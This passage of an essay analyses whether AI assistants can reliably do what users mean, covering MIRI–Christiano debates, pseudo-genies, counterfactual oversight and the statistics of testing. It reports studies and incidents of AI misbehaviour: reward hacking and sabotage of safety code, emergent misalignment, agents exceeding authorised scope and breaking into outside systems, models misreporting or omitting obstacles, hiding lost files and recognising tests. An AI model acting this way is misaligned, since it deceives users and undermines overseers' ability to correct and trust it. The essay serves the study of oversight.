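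Steinhardt replied that programmers could give the AI a rule for working out its goal from evidence, rather than fixing the goal in advance. He and Yudkowsky called such a rule a *meta-utility function*. "Do what the user means" is one example, because the AI has to find out what the user means. If the rule is right, a mistake about the user's meaning is an ordinary false belief, and whatever corrects the AI's other beliefs should correct that one too. But Yudkowsky expected getting the rule right to be only about 10% of the work, and the other 90% to be building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

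Two assistants could each delete a user's signed contract and receive an angry complaint, one while following the rule "do what she meant" and the other while following "do what she will approve of". Both learn from the complaint correctly. The first concludes that she wants contracts kept. The second concludes that she complains when she notices a missing contract, which it can prevent either by keeping contracts or by making sure that she doesn't notice. Both assistants now have more accurate beliefs, but their rules differ as much as before. Steinhardt is therefore right about what an AI infers by following its rule, and Yudkowsky is right that the evidence doesn't correct the rule itself.

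Amodei hoped that most AIs with bad goals might also have bad models of the world, and so would break down before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can work without being safe, even though it has to work in order to be safe.

Developers who train an assistant with an assistance game score it by a better rule than those who use approval ratings. But the trained system isn't guaranteed to follow that rule.

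### Knowing and not caring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general form of the idea that a system can understand what people mean without being motivated to act on it. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could, with some caveats, be combined with more or less any final goal.

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of MIRI used the distinction to argue that "the genie knows but doesn't care". He was answering a common reassurance that an AI too stupid to see what people mean by "make us happy" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that one clever enough to see what they mean will do it. Bensinger replied that a very intelligent AI would understand the request better than the person making it, but would act on whatever goal its programmers had built into it at the start, when neither they nor it could have spelled out what people want. Their imperfect understanding,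 he wrote, "remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions".

It doesn't help to tell the AI to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to recognise them, because the programmers would still have to specify how to recognise them, and the AI would follow any mistake in that specification. Likewise, telling an AI to "do what I mean" works only if it already acts on what its users mean.

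Modern language models weaken one part of this argument. Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to set the AI's goal before it understood anything about people. Today's developers instead train a model on an enormous amount of human writing first, and only then train it to be an assistant. By that point the model probably already has a concept of what a user means, but this order doesn't ensure that the later training will draw on that concept. Training that rewards helpful answers could teach the model to do what the user means, to do what she will approve of, or to follow a jumble of habits that looks like either.

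### The argument over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett reopened the dispute in 2023 with the forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, generally did what people intended even when their wording was loose. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore see alignment as somewhat easier than they had before.

Barnett's claim was about *value identification*, the problem of producing an explicit function that rates how good or bad any outcome is. He did not accuse them of having predicted that AIs would fail to understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. A system that understands human values might still lie about them or keep silent, but anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was bad, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected developers to be able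 to use later models as an adequate "human value function".

MIRI had heavily emphasized this problem. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a device called the Outcome Pump resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the building explodes and throws her out. The pump also has a regret button, and it steers strongly away from any future in which the user presses that button. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes him, which meets the pump's specification because he never presses it.

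Barnett also cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI, because the broom's objective left out things Mickey cared about. GPT-4 would not make that mistake if someone described the situation to it. Barnett inferred that MIRI had expected two hard problems, writing down what people want and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than expected. Bensinger had conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI handling language so well so early.

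Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument, and that he himself had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The complexity of human wishes matters, he argued, because the AI's preferences have to capture them, and a small error there can be disastrous. Capturing them in the AI's predictive model is necessary but far from sufficient. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them if it could exist, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will build it.

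One way to put Barnett's point is that a programmer can now refer to human values with a brief instruction, telling an AI to ask GPT-4 what is good. A critic objected that "ring a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as brief, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender replied that a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and can't keep up with a fast machine, whereas a language model can be part of the system that is deciding. Another commenter pointed out that a better model makes every goal easier to refer to, including bad ones. Training will favour the intended goal only if that goal has become easier to learn relative to competing goals.

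Some of the disagreement was about whether "human values" means what people say they want when asked or what they would want after ideal reflection. GPT-4 is evidence about the first. A DWIM assistant also mostly needs the first, and only for one request at a time, so Barnett's observation is more relevant here than to the much larger project of aligning a superintelligence.

His standard of "about as good as humans" is more doubtful. Barnett rejected the objection that safety requires a much better function than that, calling it unreasonable and out of keeping with MIRI's own essays. But a function needs to be more reliable to guide a search than to answer questions. Suppose an intent model misjudges one plan in 10,000, and the assistant searches a million plans for the one with the highest score. The model will misjudge about 100 of them. If it gives one of those bad plans a score of 0.99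 and the best sound plan scores 0.95, the assistant will choose the bad plan. A person with the same error rate would probably answer a thousand questions without a mistake. Early writers on AI safety used the term *edge instantiation* for a related problem, that the plan that scores highest on an imperfect goal tends to be an extreme one.

In a later post, Barnett also addressed motivation. He wrote that GPT-4 might only understand or predict human morality without caring about it, but that this was less plausible than the simple explanation that its good behaviour generalises well, as one might expect in a human. This is a reasonable default, because a system that reliably does what people mean in millions of conversations is acting on some version of the concept. Experiments are needed to test whether it still does so when the situation changes.

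### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

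This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But throughout training, running to the right earned the same reward as trying to get the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

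In a second game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests few, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means to the reward. An assistant trained on nearly full disks might similarly keep freeing space for users who have plenty.

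These experiments established that an agent can competently pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, but they are weak evidence for "knows but doesn't care". The CoinRun agent had no concept of its designers or of what they meant by putting a coin in the game. A language model told to get the coin would look for it. The harder case is a system that understands what its designers meant and still acts on something else.

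### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) came across such a case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The trained model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave almost no such answers.

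A control experiment is especially relevant to a DWIM AI. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not cause the broader misbehaviour. The assistant's code was the same in both cases, but it implied different intentions. GPT-4o evidently distinguished helping a teacher from sabotaging a customer, and that distinction determined what it learned from the examples.

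So the retrained model still had its knowledge of what users want. In related work by some of the same researchers, models trained to write insecure code rated their own code low on security when asked. A small amount of training had changed how they used their knowledge of security without removing it.

In a follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that is associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model behave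 worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model, which is encouraging but also shows how easily a model's behaviour can change in either direction.

The insecure-code examples were artificial, since no company would train an assistant on them deliberately. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on the kind of coding tasks Anthropic really uses. The model could pass some of these by cheating the automatic tests, and they made sure it knew about such cheats. When it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-style questions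 fixed its behaviour in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, the model learned different things from the same behaviour depending on what that behaviour meant.

This is a warning for the simulated-human proposal. If simulated office workers seldom notice a missing contract, an assistant trained on their feedback may learn that it can destroy records and still receive the highest rating. The underlying model can already predict that people don't want this, so training may teach it to give users' wishes less weight in general. None of these studies trained a model on feedback from simulated users, so this is a conjecture. It suggests that errors in the simulated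 feedback could cause harm well beyond the folders where they occur.

### How well models infer what users leave out

Researchers have also tested the first question directly, by leaving requirements out of a request and checking whether the model meets them anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements by default. But when developers switched to another model or edited the prompt, results were twice as likely to get worse for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

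Some wishes are too personal to guess, so the assistant has to draw them out. In *UserBench* (2025), Qian, Liu and colleagues had models plan trips for simulated users who revealed their preferences gradually and often indirectly. On average, the models' answers satisfied all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time, and even the best models discovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. Both sets of results come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. UserBench also has the weaknesses of simulated users described in the previous section.

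OpenAI makes larger claims for Astra, the flagship model it released in September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". OpenAI supported its claims about alignment with a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries in its wider set of alignment tests.

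The drop from 48% to 0% is large, but the test does not measure understanding alone. A model can stay within its target because it understands what the user authorised, or because training has made it more willing to give up. OpenAI designed the test after its agents left a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the developers already knew about this failure and had good reason to train against it.

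### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped the release because its researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. They also found that it had trouble with what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

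*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described the decision to shelve the model as a matter of trade-offs, saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

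That detail makes a pure failure of understanding less likely. GPT-6.1 was more capable than its predecessor, which had done well at staying within scope, so it would be surprising if it were worse at understanding what users authorise. A simpler explanation is that it still understood the limits on its tasks, but training it to finish them also trained it to give those limits less weight.

The public evidence doesn't establish this, however. OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 to handle more complex tasks with less help, and longer tasks raise harder questions about what a user has allowed. If the office worker asks an agent to "get the archive into shape for the auditors", it is debatable whether she has authorised the agent to email a former colleague for a missing invoice. A model that oversteps in such cases may have misunderstood her wishes, not disregarded them. To tell which happened, researchers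 would need to know whether the model classed its actions as unauthorised when it took them. Suppose it could pick out 95 of 100 unauthorised actions when shown them in a list, but took 30 of the same actions while working. Poor understanding could then explain only a few of the 30. The press reports on GPT-6.1 contain no such comparison, though they say OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

The inaccurate reports to users are slightly stronger evidence that a model meant to mislead, since it usually has a record of what it has just done. But they could still be unintentional, because a model that has learned from thousands of confident summaries may write another one regardless of how the work went.

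In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that documents made by the new model follow the user's directions more closely. After a pause, OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off. This restriction limits what a model can reach, regardless of its understanding or goals.

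The safety report for GPT-6.2 is less reassuring than the product claims. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, the assistant might notice that it can't open the folder of signed contracts but still tell the office worker that the archive is complete, leaving out a fact she needs. The quoted summary doesn't explain why this happens. The model may have judged the obstacle unimportant, or training may have favoured reports that sound finished.

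OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi expects tests to become more misleading as this continues, and regards an unchanged score as a sign that the situation is getting worse. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test understands what its testers want, but its behaviour in the test is poor evidence of what it will do for the office worker. She would be safer if something outside the assistant compared its plan with her wishes before it touched her files.

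## Consulting simulated humans before each action

A simulated human could do that comparison. Before each action, the assistant would predict what the office worker would say about it, and then obey the prediction. It would have to answer thousands of narrow questions, such as whether she would let it delete this file, but it wouldn't need a general concept of what she means.

### From centuries of reflection to a few hours

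The idea began with a much larger question. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by describing how to find them. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this precise. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises his proposal in roughly these steps:

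1. Write down a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify a simulated environment in which that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Give the AI whatever utility function the person finally settles on.

The AI would work from its best estimate of the simulation's result, so nobody would have to run the simulation. The steps above are supposed to define a utility function in the same way that "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" defines an exact number, even though nobody can count those primes.

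*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every simplification in the brain model is a hidden ethical decision. Hungry people are less generous, so a modeller might leave hunger out, but a simulated person who can't feel hunger may lose sympathy with people who do. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

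Christiano's later proposal requires much less. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate it on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh actually rates almost no actions, so he can oversee many agents at once. Christiano chose a few hours partly because that much reflection probably won't change a person's priorities unpredictably, as centuries of it might.

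A lot depends on how Hugh rates. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by barely penalising needless caution. If he gives the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, its expected rating becomes

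0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99901

and Arthur takes the detour.

This differs from an assistant that tries to win approval, like the one in the previous section that could avoid complaints by hiding the loss of a contract. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains the difference, building on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An approval-directed assistant predicts what the office worker, as she is now, would think of the plan itself. She would immediately reject a plan to delete the contract and make sure she never finds out, and it doesn't matter that she would be perfectly content afterwards.

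Byrnes doubts that anyone yet knows how to build this. A useful AI would need billions or trillions of such judgements, so a learned substitute has to make them, and its answers may differ from the human's. The method is also limited by what the human knows, because if an AI designing new materials considers an idea she has never heard of, an accurate prediction would be that she has no opinion on it.

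### Polling a crowd

Others proposed asking several simulated people. In an early forum discussion, one participant suggested a program that would describe what a proposed AI would do in various situations, show this to simulations of a sample of people, and check whether they endorsed it. A sceptic imagined that some people would be delighted, some would be appalled, some would defer to the computer, and others would bring up something irrelevant. The sceptic couldn't tell whether the AI would have passed. The proposer thought endorsement should work like consent to sex, with only active enthusiasm counting as a yes. Neither thought the check would guarantee safety, since an action can go wrong even if people approved of its description.

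In 2020, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, a forum post suggested using such a model as the crowd. An AI could describe each action it was considering and ask a simulated person, or an ensemble of them, to judge it. The post's example was asking whether Jean-Luc Picard, the captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips. The poll might stop the worst actions even if it didn't find the best one.

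It matters how the AI counts the votes. Suppose only 5% of office workers would spot a signed contract on a long deletion list, and the assistant shows the list to 100 simulated workers. If they notice things independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A majority vote would still pass the list almost every time. If a single objection can stop the action, the assistant will catch the contract but also stop many harmless actions. If each simulated worker objects needlessly 2% of the time, at least one will object to 87% of harmless lists.

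The 99.4% is also too optimistic if one language model plays all 100 workers, because they will tend to miss the same things. If they all make exactly the same mistakes, 100 votes are no more accurate than one.

### The pseudo-genie

In December 2015, the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* included a careful argument over replacing a person with a prediction of that person. In Bostrom's terminology, a *genie* is an AI that carries out a series of limited orders, and a *sovereign* is one that pursues long-term goals by itself. Yudkowsky thought a genie might be much easier to build safely. His genie would describe its plans and their likely consequences so that people could check them, then act and wait for the next request.

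Christiano thought this checking would soon become impractical, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. They would often need help from other AIs, which would need their own human supervision. He also doubted that a genie could carry out orders well unless it could predict its user fairly accurately. If it could make such predictions, developers might as well use them.

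So he asked Yudkowsky to imagine a genie that behaves safely with a human operator, and convert it into a *pseudo-genie*. Whenever the genie would have consulted its operator, or given her a chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie consults her only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts what she would say and behaves as if she had said it.

Christiano made two claims about this machine. His *weak claim* was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie also fails catastrophically. His *strong claim* was that, provided the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or the real genie also fails catastrophically.

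The weak claim is nearly a tautology, since two machines that receive the same answers will do the same things. The strong claim would be much more useful, because no predictor is always accurate, but a good one might avoid blunders.

Christiano argued for it on the grounds that the worst outcomes are easy to predict. He did not expect a pseudo-genie to predict that he would give orders that foreseeably led to his own death, and it wouldn't need a full account of human values to get that right. He thought that predicting people as well as they ordinarily predict one another would be more than enough. Smaller errors might lead the machine to do things people didn't quite want, but he counted these among its everyday mistakes because they wouldn't turn it towards alien goals. He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about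 to replace the human, and so predicts absurd answers.

### What Yudkowsky accepted

In his reply of 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) agreed that the weak claim was true "so long as nothing goes wrong" and listed some things that could go wrong.

One problem was memory. Suppose the assistant first asks the office worker whether it may move her contracts into the archive folder, and 99 questions later asks whether it may delete that folder. If she had answered all 100 questions herself, she would remember the contracts. But if the pseudo-genie predicted her first 99 answers, she has never heard of the move, and if it consults her on the last question, she may agree to delete the folder with her contracts in it. To match the original genie, the pseudo-genie must predict the answers of someone with memories that she doesn't have.

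Another concern was that replacing the real operator with a predicted one might change what the genie proposes. Yudkowsky worried about plans that score well because the operator would mistakenly approve something extreme. The operator would die even though the prediction of their approval was correct. By Christiano's definition, the pseudo-genie gets no extra chances to find such a plan, because it consults the prediction only where the genie would have consulted the person. In practice, developers would be tempted to give it extra chances, because a predicted operator can review far more versions of a plan than a real one can.

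His main doubt was whether the predictions would be good enough. He didn't expect most of the DWIM genies that people would want to build to be knowably reliable predictors "at all the most critical junctures". If a genie did have that ability, he thought converting it would take far less work than building it had. So he and Christiano mostly agreed on the weak claim, and disagreed about how well such an AI could predict people. (Yudkowsky also made an exception for mindcrime.)

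### The tenth barrel

Yudkowsky argued against the strong claim with an example of ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, but that one holds white balls, and the human shouts that red is nothing like white.

The prediction was reasonable on the AI's evidence, since Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10 in 11 chance of another red after nine in a row, but the human saw it as an absurd mistake. The strong claim therefore depends on who decides what is "obviously and badly wrong". If the standard is what a good statistician would conclude from the data, the claim is false, because a pseudo-genie can make only reasonable predictions and still cause a catastrophe. If the standard is the human's own reaction, the claim stands, but good reasoning from past data does not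 prevent blunders. Yudkowsky took this gap between reasonable inference and human judgment to be the reason for keeping people involved.

The barrels stand for questions of value whose answers don't follow from the answers to earlier questions. Suppose nine colleagues have left the firm, and each time the office worker told the assistant to delete that colleague's personal folder. The tenth colleague has died. A current language model would probably check with the worker before deleting his folder, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about grief. Christiano makes a similar point in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need examples of dropped boxes to predict an objection to dropping them.

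The case has to be one that general knowledge doesn't cover. For example, the dead man's folder might hold a chatbot that he had trained on his own letters. His colleague may immediately feel that deleting it would be terrible, or that keeping it would be. Few people have ever faced the question, and the nine earlier folders contain nothing relevant to it.

### One remark in a hundred rounds

Yudkowsky's other example, which doesn't depend on hidden facts, supposes that a human makes a vital remark in about 1 round in 100. The office worker, for instance, usually answers "go ahead", but occasionally she asks whether last night's backup worked. It didn't, and the backups have been failing for weeks.

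For any single round, the most likely answer is "go ahead", and a pseudo-genie that predicts it will be right 99% of the time. But if the rounds are independent, the chance that the real woman asks about the backup at least once in 100 rounds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The predicted woman never asks the question, whether the conversation lasts 100 rounds or 100,000. Predicting the whole conversation at once doesn't help if the AI still picks the most likely version. A hundred rounds of "go ahead" has a probability of 37%, 99 times that of any particular conversation in which she asks the question exactly once.

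No single prediction here is a blunder, so this is a counterexample to the strong claim. The weak claim still holds, because at least one prediction was inaccurate whenever the real woman would have asked, and in the other 37% of cases the original genie would have carried on too.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a person who has been silent for 99 rounds is very likely to speak in the 100th, so a predictor that left out the remark in that round would be making a large and visible error. This is true if the person makes a point of asking at least once every hundred rounds, but not if the rounds are independent, because a remark is then no more likely in the 100th round than in any other. Yudkowsky also thought that a predictor that covered only part of human behaviour might miss such a pattern, and he worried about cases with no final round, in which things slowly get worse over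 a million simulated rounds.

Yudkowsky also gave a related example, which he thought less likely. A genie might have its operator check for a problem from ten different angles. If she has a 70% chance of missing it on each check, independently of the others, she will catch it at least once 97% of the time. A machine that predicts the likeliest result of each check will never catch it, because it predicts a miss every time. He expected real people's misses to be correlated, in which case the original genie would often fail too.

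### Sampling the answer

The natural fix is to sample each answer according to its predicted probability. The simulated office worker then has a 1% chance of asking about the backup in each round, and a 63% chance of asking at least once in 100 rounds, the same as the real worker.

This works only if the probabilities are right, and small ones are hard to get right. If the predictor puts the chance of the question at 0.1% when it should be 1%, the simulated woman will ask within 100 rounds only 9.5% of the time. Developers would need about 300 real answers to notice. (With a true rate of 1%, a run of 300 answers without the question happens about 5% of the time.)

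Simulated objections can also come at the wrong time. The question about the backup is useful in any round, but "Wait, that's the folder for the lawsuit" is useful only in the round that concerns that folder. If the real woman would recognise the folder and the predictor can't tell it from the others, sampling will produce the right number of objections but put most of them in the wrong rounds. The simulated woman objects to the lawsuit folder only 1% of the time, when the real woman would certainly have objected.

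Sampling also reproduces her careless mistakes, so if she approves a disastrous plan one time in a thousand, the simulation will too. Christiano's Arthur avoids this by averaging over the ratings Hugh might give, so even a small chance of a very bad rating can rule an action out.

### Asking the real person

Christiano suggested in the thread that a classifier trained to flag any instruction with a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection would catch most of the instructions a person would object to. The assistant could then take the flagged cases to the office worker. Christiano added that something might go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to get past the classifier, but he thought such optimisation should never happen.

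This rule works well when the risk is concentrated in a few cases. In the backup example, though, every round carries the same 1% chance, so a threshold of 1% sends all 100 rounds to her and a threshold of 2% sends none. The rule does worse with the tenth barrel, because an AI that has seen 10,000 red barrels and no others will be almost certain about the next one. Arbital notes that, in general, an AI can ask its user about an ambiguous situation only if it has identified the situation as ambiguous.

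*Approval directed agents* contains a better rule for such cases. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows. The assistant doesn't need to predict the office worker's opinion to see that it is about to destroy the only copy of something. It still has to recognise which losses are serious, but that is usually easier than knowing what she would say. This is probably the most useful remedy for her files, though it doesn't prevent damage that builds up through thousands of low-stakes decisions.

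### Random checks

The remaining remedy is the small chance of consulting a real person that Christiano built into the pseudo-genie, an arrangement he calls a *human in the counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs feedback, it consults a person with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Whether or not it does, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The real answer can arrive long after the decision, so the person can take hours over a choice that the machine made in a second. Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* records a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study this arrangement.

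Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why checking decisions at random removes the usual worry about distribution shift. If the system can't predict which decisions people will check, the checked decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a predictor that does well on them must also do well overall.

But a system that does well overall can still cause rare disasters. At a checking rate of 0.001%, the office worker's forty thousand files would lead to 0.4 real questions on average. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic. A check will then fall on a catastrophic decision about once in ten billion decisions, after about 100,000 catastrophes. If the answer comes after the action, even that check only improves later predictions.

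People may also behave oddly when something very improbable happens to them. *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that this is a risk for any method that relies on such events. If an operator has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a call, she may assume that a call is a drill. Christiano's arrangement largely avoids this, because one person can oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions every day. However, this reviewer isn't the office worker and may not know which of the worker's drafts matter.

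### Accuracy at critical moments

Part of verification is easier when the machine obeys predictions of the user's answers, because developers can compare each predicted answer with the real one. They don't have to decide whether the answer expresses a preference or a mistake, which they couldn't determine from choices alone. However, the machine will obey the user's mistakes too. Developers couldn't check a general concept of intent this way.

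They would still have to show that the predictions are right in the cases where mistakes matter most. Suppose the office worker can't do without 4 of the forty thousand files. A predictor that is wrong about those 4 and right about all the others is 99.99% accurate. The accuracy scores in the Park study are also averages, so they don't measure accuracy on a handful of files like these.

Christiano would reply that the gravest errors are also the easiest to avoid, and he is probably right about orders that would kill the operator. He expected predictors to be good enough by the time AI was broadly at human level, since they never need superhuman ability. Yudkowsky thought complete coverage might take something like a molecular-level examination of a programmer's brain. A lost contract falls between these cases because it matters a great deal to one person but looks like any other file to someone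 who doesn't know her business. Developers would need her real answers about those 4 files, and they can't find the files by looking for the AI's uncertain predictions.

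## Testing the learned understanding

The most direct way to find out whether the assistant would delete one of those 4 files is to give it many folders and count its mistakes. Simulated users make this practical at a scale that would be impossible with real people. But a perfect score with simulated users is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean record shows

Let p be the chance that the assistant makes a serious mistake in one trial, such as deleting a file its user needed. If the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

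(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n trials with no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n trials would produce at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 trials with no mistakes, the bound is 0.03%. If each trial is a decision about one file, an assistant failing at that rate would still lose about 12 of the office worker's forty thousand files.

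A reliability of 99.999999% allows one failure in 100 million trials, so demonstrating it takes about 300 million trials without a failure. At thirty seconds each, trials with real people would take 2.5 million hours. If a simulated trial takes ten seconds of computing and developers run 10,000 at a time, they can finish in three and a half days.

Drug companies use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, although it can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. This happens because the bound depends only on the size of the trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows confidence levels other than 95%. At 99%, the bound is roughly 4.6/n.

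*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no adverse events doesn't mean none occurred, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for them. If the simulated office worker notices only one lost contract in ten, the rate of noticed failures is a tenth of the real rate, so the bound on the real rate is ten times higher, or 0.3% after 10,000 trials. Developers can avoid this by checking the folder themselves, since they know what they put in it, but they will find only the kinds of losses they thought to check for.

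The bound is also an average over everything in the test. If one sampled file in 1,000 is a signed contract, 10,000 trials include about 10 contracts. An assistant that kept all 10 might still delete up to 26% of contracts (the exact bound, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials). Developers can fix this by including many more contracts in the test, if they know that contracts matter. Running the same 100 folders 100 times each doesn't help much, because the test still samples only 100 folders. Up to 3% of all folders could contain something that the assistant always gets wrong.

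### From simulated users to real ones

All these bounds apply to the situations the developers sampled from. To carry them over to real users, the developers need to know how different the two kinds of interaction are. One measure is the *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event:

distance = the maximum, over all events, of |probability with simulated users − probability with real users|

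An event can be anything that might happen in an interaction, such as the user mentioning a contract. "The assistant makes a serious mistake" is also an event, so its probability can't differ by more than the distance either. Therefore

failure rate with real users ≤ failure rate with simulated users + distance

With a distance of 0.02, more testing soon stops helping:

| Clean simulated trials | Bound for simulated users | Bound for real users |
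|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 2.0003% |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 2.000001% |

The failure rate can be that high. Suppose 2% of real users call their contracts folder "the red binder", no simulated user does, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.02. If the assistant always mistakes the red binder for rubbish, it fails 2% of real users but passes every simulated test, however many the developers run.

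Small differences also accumulate. If the simulated user's next message can differ from a real user's by a distance of 0.02 at every turn, the distance over ten turns can reach 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18.

A defender of simulation can reply that this bound is the worst case. The real failure rate reaches it only if the assistant fails in exactly the interactions that the simulator leaves out, and most differences between simulated and real users probably don't affect which files the assistant deletes. GPT-4o's excessive politeness is enough to put the distance for a single turn above 0.3, but that doesn't mean a third of real users will lose their contracts.

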